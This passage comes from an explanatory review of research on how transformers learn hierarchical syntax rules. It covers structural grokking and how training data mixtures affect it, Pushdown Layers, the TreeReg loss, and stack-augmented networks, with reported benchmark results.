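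For question formation, they kept the ambiguous questions the same and changed only the statements that the model had to copy. When all the statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. None of the 50 seeds learned it when the statements were all right-branching or when there were no copying examples.

Part of that failure may come from unfamiliarity with the test sentences. When the models had only right-branching statements to copy, their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four auxiliaries. But when Qin and colleagues made just 1% of the copied statements center-embedded, accuracy fell to 0%. The models had now seen such sentences and consistently applied the linear rule to them. Exposure alone therefore wasn't enough, and the balance between the two kinds of sentence mattered. When all the copied statements were center-embedded,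 replacing just 1% of them with right-branching ones made hierarchical generalization much less likely.

The tense results support the same conclusion. Here, center-embedded sentences can appear in the main task without revealing the rule, as long as the nouns match in number. When these sentences made up 5% of the data, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences. As the share increased towards half, most seeds succeeded on both kinds of test sentence.

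Mixing the two kinds also made training unstable. In-domain accuracy stayed perfect, but accuracy on the question generalization set could change widely from one checkpoint to the next. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by averaging the change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Runs that stabilized ended near 100% or 0% whatever the mixture, while unstable runs often ended in between. A mean over a few seeds, such as Ahuja and colleagues' 75%, can therefore be far from where most individual runs stabilize. Murty and colleagues' count of seeds that passed 80% may also include some whose accuracy later fell.

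The number of different syntax trees in the training data had its own effect. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded statements, and varied only how many distinct trees the statements had:

- With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the models had memorized particular structures. In a closer look at models that had seen a single tree, they applied the hierarchical rule to that tree and similar ones, and guessed on very different ones.
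- With roughly 5 to 20 trees, accuracy on the generalization set swung up and down.
- With 50 or more, training reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

They repeated the experiment with statements that were 99% right-branching, varying the trees in the other 1%. The same three stages appeared, except that the models trained on the most varied data settled on the linear rule. Variety in the training data thus leads a model towards some general rule, and the kinds of sentence in the data influence which rule it learns.

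### Memorization or a competing rule

Murty and colleagues describe structural grokking as a shift from memorization to generalization, like the one in the division experiment, while Qin and colleagues see it as a shift from one general rule to another. In the division experiment, the network at first failed on new equations of the same kind as its training equations. In the question task, however, models handle new in-domain sentences almost perfectly before they learn the hierarchical rule, which they could not do by memorizing individual sentences.

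When Qin and colleagues trained models on the original question data, every run's score on the generalization set dropped to 0% once training loss had converged, and only later began to improve. A score of 0% suggests that the models were following the linear rule, which is consistent with the linear heads that Ahuja and colleagues found by step 6,000. A change of rule therefore describes the evidence from this dataset better than memorization does, although memorization better describes the models that saw only a few kinds of syntax tree.

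Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between training sentences that favour different rules, and argue that without this competition a model learns one rule straight away. Ahuja and colleagues' model with 10,000 added hierarchical examples did generalize perfectly within a few thousand steps. But those examples also gave it the correct answer directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the competition.

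## Pushdown Layers: building a record of sentence structure into attention

Long training led some standard transformers to front the right auxiliary in sentences they had never had to turn into questions. But in the grokking paper, Murty and colleagues say that the architecture cannot handle unbounded recursion, the placing of phrases inside phrases without limit. In *Pushdown Layers*, the same four researchers added a record of sentence structure to the attention mechanism by hand.

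### Why deep nesting is hard for attention

Programs that process nested structures usually keep a stack, a list that they can change only at the top. A program that matches brackets, for example, adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes the top one when it reaches a closing bracket, so the bracket to close next is always on top. A parser, a program that works out a sentence's syntax tree, can use a stack in a similar way with two operations. A shift puts the next word on the stack as its own constituent, and a reduce replaces the top two constituents with one that combines them. Shifting *red* and then *apples*, then reducing, gives [red apples].

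Attention has no stack, so a transformer has to use its vectors to encode the information a stack would hold. Shunyu Yao and colleagues showed in 2021 that transformers can do this for brackets nested up to a fixed depth. In 2020, Michael Hahn had proved that attention cannot recognize Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets, at unlimited depth if each head can look at only one position.

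Experiments also show that transformers have trouble with deep nesting. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, He (2025) trained a GPT-2 model to evaluate true-or-false expressions with at most five operations. On expressions with ten operations, its accuracy fell from 80% at four levels of nesting to 51%, about chance, at seven. He argues that each layer can work out only one level of nesting. But eight-layer models were at most a percentage point better than four-layer ones, so the number of layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

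Ordinary English rarely nests this deeply, and large models handle difficult sentences better than people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that GPT-5 with extended reasoning averaged 88.9% on several kinds of hard sentence, including some with two levels of center embedding, while people averaged 28.3%. The case for adding a stack is therefore strongest for models with little training data, and for sentences nested more deeply than any in the training data.

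### The stack tape

A Pushdown Layer is an attention layer with access to a stack, and it can replace an ordinary attention layer. It is named after the pushdown automaton, a simple theoretical machine with a stack. As the model produces a sentence, it keeps a "stack tape" that records each token's depth inside the constituent that currently contains it. A word that hasn't joined any other has depth 0, and each reduce involving a word adds one to its depth.

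With each new word, the model also chooses where to attach it. Attaching a word to itself means a shift and nothing more. Attaching it to an earlier constituent means reducing until the new word and that constituent are part of the same phrase. Murty and colleagues illustrate this with *The dog is happy*:

| New word | Attaches to | Constituents on the stack | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | itself | [The] | [0] |
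| dog | The | [The dog] | [1, 1] |
| is | itself | [The dog] [is] | [1, 1, 0] |
| happy | The dog | [[The dog] [is happy]] | [2, 2, 2, 2] |

The last step has two reduces. The first joins *happy* to *is* and gives both words a depth of 1, so the tape reads [1, 1, 1, 1]. The second joins [is happy] to [The dog] and adds one to all four depths. If *happy* had attached to *is*, the process would have stopped after the first reduce, with [The dog] and [is happy] still separate.

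To choose the attachment, the model computes a vector for the new word from the word itself and the previous token's final-layer vector. It scores this vector against the last token of each constituent on the stack, such as *dog* for [The dog] in the example, and against itself for the option of a plain shift. The model has to choose before it processes the rest of the sentence. Attaching *happy* to [The dog] would be wrong if the sentence continued with, say, *about the walk*.

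The tape affects the rest of the network through attention. In an ordinary layer, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well a "query" computed from *i* matches a "key" computed from *j*. A Pushdown Layer adds a learned vector *d*(*i*,*j*), the depth embedding, to the vector from which it computes the key:

score(*i*,*j*) = (*W*_key [*h*(*j*) + *d*(*i*,*j*)]) · (*W*_query *h*(*i*))

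Each layer has its own embedding for every depth, and *d*(*i*,*j*) is the embedding for token *j*'s current depth. Multiplying out the brackets gives the ordinary score plus a second term, which raises or lowers attention according to depth. The network then turns the scores into attention weights as usual.

The model can learn to use depth in any way. After *My walrus who doesn't sing*, the tape could read [2, 2, 2, 3, 3], and a head could learn to give less weight to the words at depth 3 when predicting the main auxiliary. The benefit is more direct for brackets. If the model has joined the finished pair in "([]", the tape reads [0, 1, 1], and the latest token at depth 0 is the bracket to close next.

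One weakness is that the model doesn't revise its earlier vectors when the tape changes. In *The dog in the park*, the model computes the vector for *in* using the tape [1, 1, 0]. By the time it reaches *park*, the same three words have depths [2, 2, 2], but the vector for *in* still reflects the old depths.

### Training and the cost of keeping a tape

Training requires sentences paired with syntax trees, most of which Murty and colleagues got from an automatic parser. The trees determine the correct tape and attachment at every word, so the researchers can compute both in advance and train on all positions of a sentence at once, as with an ordinary transformer. The model learns to predict the next word and the correct attachment together.

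At test time there is no tree, and the model has to build its own. It assigns a joint probability to a sentence *x* and a parse *y*:

*p*(*x*,*y*) = Π *p*(word *k* | earlier words, tape) · *p*(attachment *k* | earlier words, tape)

The probability of the sentence alone is the sum of its joint probabilities with each possible parse, and there are far too many parses to list. Murty and colleagues approximate the sum with beam search, which extends the 300 most probable partial parses at each word and drops the rest. Beam search also lets the model keep several parses when the words so far don't settle whether a phrase has ended.

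The tape needs a lot of memory. In ordinary attention, a token has one key that all later tokens share. In a Pushdown Layer, a token's depth can change with each later token, so the layer stores a separate key for every pair of tokens. A 512-token window therefore needs 512 times as many keys. The number of multiplications stays about the same, but ordinary attention runs faster in practice.

Syntactic language models generate a sentence together with its parse, and earlier ones usually wrote the parse tree into the text. Transformer Grammars, which Laurent Sartran and colleagues introduced in 2022, generate opening and closing brackets between the words, roughly tripling the sequence length. When a phrase closes, the model combines its parts into one vector, and a mask prevents later tokens from attending to the words inside. Pushdown Layers leave the text unchanged and let the network learn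 how much to ignore finished phrases.

### Results on brackets and English

Murty and colleagues first trained six-layer models on 100,000 strings from Dyck(20,10), whose brackets nest at most 10 deep. They also trained the standard model to predict attachments, so any advantage of the Pushdown model would have to come from using the tape in attention. On strings nested 15 to 50 deep, the Pushdown model chose the correct closing bracket 68.3% of the time and the standard one 40.6%. The gap also widened with distance to the matching bracket, from 96.5% versus 90.0% at 50 tokens to 42.9% versus 14.1% at 300.

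These results are compatible with structural grokking on Dyck strings, because the grokking study tested new bracket patterns up to depth 10 and this one tested greater depths. The Pushdown model made many mistakes even with a stack, possibly because training never adjusts the embeddings for depths absent from the training data.

For English, the team trained 16-layer models on newspaper sentences from the BLLIP corpus and evaluated them with two collections of grammar tests. BLiMP consists of pairs of slightly different sentences, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. The SG test suites check whether the probabilities a model gives particular words rise and fall as grammar predicts. For example, the final verb should be less probable in *The painting that the artist deteriorated painted* than in *The painting that the artist painted deteriorated*.

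The Pushdown model scored 75.6 on BLiMP, against 70.1 for the standard model. On the SG suites it scored 82.3 against 69.5, about the same as Transformer Grammars at 82.5. Its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token (lower is better), was 19.9 against 20.1, so it improved on grammar without getting worse at ordinary prediction.

Some evidence suggests that the layers work as intended. On sentences such as *The author that hurt the senators is*, the Pushdown model got the verb right nearly 80% of the time and the standard model less than 60%. The Pushdown model also attended less to the distracting noun, *senators*. Its parses were accurate too, with an F1 score of 95.3 against hand-annotated trees, compared with 94.7 for the parser that had annotated its training data.

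The one independent replication found much smaller gains. In *GiLT*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Pushdown model on a different version of the transformer and trained it on the same corpus. They tested it on a tenth of BLiMP and all but one part of the SG suites, so the scores are best compared within each study.

| Study | Model | BLiMP | SG suites | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
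| Murty and colleagues | Standard | 70.1 | 69.5 | 20.1 |
| Murty and colleagues | Pushdown | 75.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Standard | 75.1 | 72.1 | 14.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pushdown | 74.0 | 74.6 | 14.6 |

The gain on the SG suites fell from 12.8 points to 2.5, and BLiMP got slightly worse. Transformer Grammars scored 79.6 on the SG suites in this comparison, well ahead of the Pushdown model. Part of the original advantage may have come from comparing against a weak standard model, since Huang and colleagues' standard model nearly matched the original Pushdown model on BLiMP.

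Huang and colleagues' own model extends the idea from trees to graphs that link words by their roles in the sentence's meaning, for example linking a verb to the person acting. Their best version scored 79.7 on the SG suites, while a larger standard transformer scored 71.8, so the extra parameters don't explain the improvement.

Syntactic language models might also succeed simply because the added brackets give them more steps of computation. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* by writing trees that always branch left or always branch right into the text. On the SG suites, models scored 54.2 with left-branching trees and 42.5 with right-branching trees, compared with 73.1 with real syntax and 64.1 with no brackets, so longer inputs alone don't explain the gains.

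Murty and colleagues also tested whether structure reduces the amount of training text a model needs. They built WikiTrees, a dataset of over 100 million tokens of automatically parsed Wikipedia articles, and replaced the last six layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 design with Pushdown Layers. Trained on 10 million tokens, this model did as well on the SG suites as a standard model trained on about 40 million. Overall, they estimated that the model with Pushdown Layers needed three to five times less training text.

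Pushdown Layers gave a small benefit to a model that had already learned from a large amount of text. The researchers added them to the larger GPT-2-medium, trained it further on WikiTrees and then fine-tuned it on four text-classification tasks. On three of the four tasks, it beat an ordinary GPT-2 given the same further training, but by less than a point each time. The scores are averages of three runs with no error ranges, so the differences could be due to chance.

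The method needs parsed text, which limits where it can be used. Many languages lack a good parser, and web pages and computer code don't divide neatly into parsed sentences. Murty and colleagues tested it only on English and artificial strings of brackets, and left learning without parse trees for future work.

### Turning tree-likeness into a training loss

Nandi, Manning and Murty later used syntax trees in training without changing the transformer, in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (2025). They added a training loss called TreeReg, based on the idea behind SCI that a phrase's vector should depend little on its surroundings. The trained model needs no parser or stack.

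SCI requires a second, masked run for each span, which would be slow in training. TreeReg instead compares vectors that the model has already computed. Let *h*(*j*) be the output of a few chosen attention heads at word *j*, scaled to length 1. The independence of the span from word *i* to word *j* is

SCIN(*i*,*j*) = ‖orth(*h*(*j*), *h*(*i*−1))‖ + ‖orth(*h*(*j*+1), *h*(*j*))‖

where orth(*x*,*y*) is the part of *x* at right angles to *y*. The score is high when the vector at the end of the span points in a different direction from the vectors just before and just after the span. High values therefore mean independence, the reverse of SCI.

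The loss rewards the model for making the correct phrases the most independent ones. For every constituent, it considers each way of splitting the words in two and adds up the SCIN of the two parts to get a split score *s*(*q*). If the correct split comes after word *p*, then

loss = log Σ exp *s*(*q*) − *s*(*p*), summed over all possible splits *q*

*Red apples are delicious* can be split in three places. If all three splits have the same score, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. If the correct split, after *apples*, scores one point higher than the other two, the loss falls to 0.55. Training sums this loss over all constituents in the correct tree and adds the total to the usual next-word loss. Applying this extra loss to a quarter of the heads at every tenth step made training about 25% slower.

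Nandi and colleagues trained four-layer models on McCoy and colleagues' two tasks for 500,000 steps, with four seeds each. On the question task, the TreeReg models averaged 99.6% on the generalization set, compared with 42.1% for the standard models. They settled after 43,000 steps on average, while the standard models took 460,000. On the tense task, the TreeReg models averaged 90.4%, compared with 47.2%, but took nearly as long to settle as the standard models.

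The researchers deliberately made the models more tree-like, so their result is better evidence that tree-like computation helps generalization than the earlier correlations were. But the loss also used correct trees, including trees for the copied statements whose subjects contained a clause. The models learned from these trees which words formed the subject, so the result can't show which rule a transformer would learn from ambiguous text alone.

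On ordinary English, a TreeReg model trained on BLLIP scored 80.0 on the SG suites, against 71.9 for a standard model, and 74.8 on BLiMP, against 72.2. The largest gain on the SG suites, 9.5 points, came from a model trained mostly on Wikipedia, with some parsed newspaper text. Nandi and colleagues also trained a model with random trees. It scored 71.8 on the SG suites, no better than the standard model, so the gain there depends on correct syntax. Its BLiMP score still rose to 73.4, so nearly half the improvement on that test came without correct syntax.

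TreeReg also reduced the harm from shortcuts in a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on MoNLI, a set of examples designed to expose shortcuts. Accuracy was 1.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 43.5% with TreeReg, a difference of 41.6 points (the paper's abstract gives 41.2). But the model had scored 50.3% before any fine-tuning, so TreeReg mostly prevented systematically wrong answers rather than making the model good at the test.

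### Stacks that need no parse trees

Pushdown Layers and TreeReg both depend on a parser. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, asked whether a transformer with a stack would favour hierarchical rules after training on plain sentences alone. In one or two of its five layers, they replaced ordinary attention with a stack whose operations are weighted by the network. It might push a vector with weight 0.7 and pop one with weight 0.3, and the output blends the results. Training can therefore adjust the stack like any other part of the network, without anyone specifying the correct operations. In their nondeterministic version, the stack tracks all possible sequences of operations at once, so the model isn't limited to one parse.

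The models had only about 200,000 parameters, and training ended soon after they stopped improving on in-domain examples, well short of the long runs in the grokking study. *StackTrans* (2025) offers some evidence that learned stacks can work in larger models. It puts them between the layers of a 360-million-parameter language model, which outperformed several open models two to three times its size. But those models also differ from it in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the stack's effect.

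DuSell and Cotterell scored whole questions as well as first words, and measured the probability a model gives each answer instead of checking only its top choice. The table shows their results on the English question generalization set, as percentages averaged over five runs.

| Model | Whole question, hierarchical | Whole question, linear | First word, hierarchical | First word, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
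| Plain transformer | 0.5 | 11.2 | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| One stack layer | 31.8 | 1.8 | 73.2 | 26.8 |
| Two stack layers | 19.1 | 6.7 | 86.2 | 13.5 |

The model with one nondeterministic stack layer produced the whole correct question 32% of the time on average, while earlier work typically got 0%. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The advantage was less clear on other tasks. On a version of the tense task, the same model still slightly favored the linear rule. On German questions, it always began with the right verb but almost never produced a correct question.

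The plain transformer appears to favour the hierarchical rule when judged by first words, and the linear rule when judged by whole questions. It usually fronted the main auxiliary, but then almost never finished the question correctly. When it fronted the first auxiliary, it completed the linear rule's version about a third of the time. It got 99.9% of in-domain examples completely right, so these failures were not due to a general inability to write questions.

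To form the question correctly, the model has to move the right auxiliary to the front, remove it from its original place, and leave the auxiliary inside the subject alone. First-word scores measure only the first of these steps. Whole-question scores cover all three, but they also count unrelated errors, which is why McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word. The models in the grokking study trained for much longer than DuSell and Cotterell's, so they may have completed more of the questions correctly, but their first-word scores can't show whether they did.
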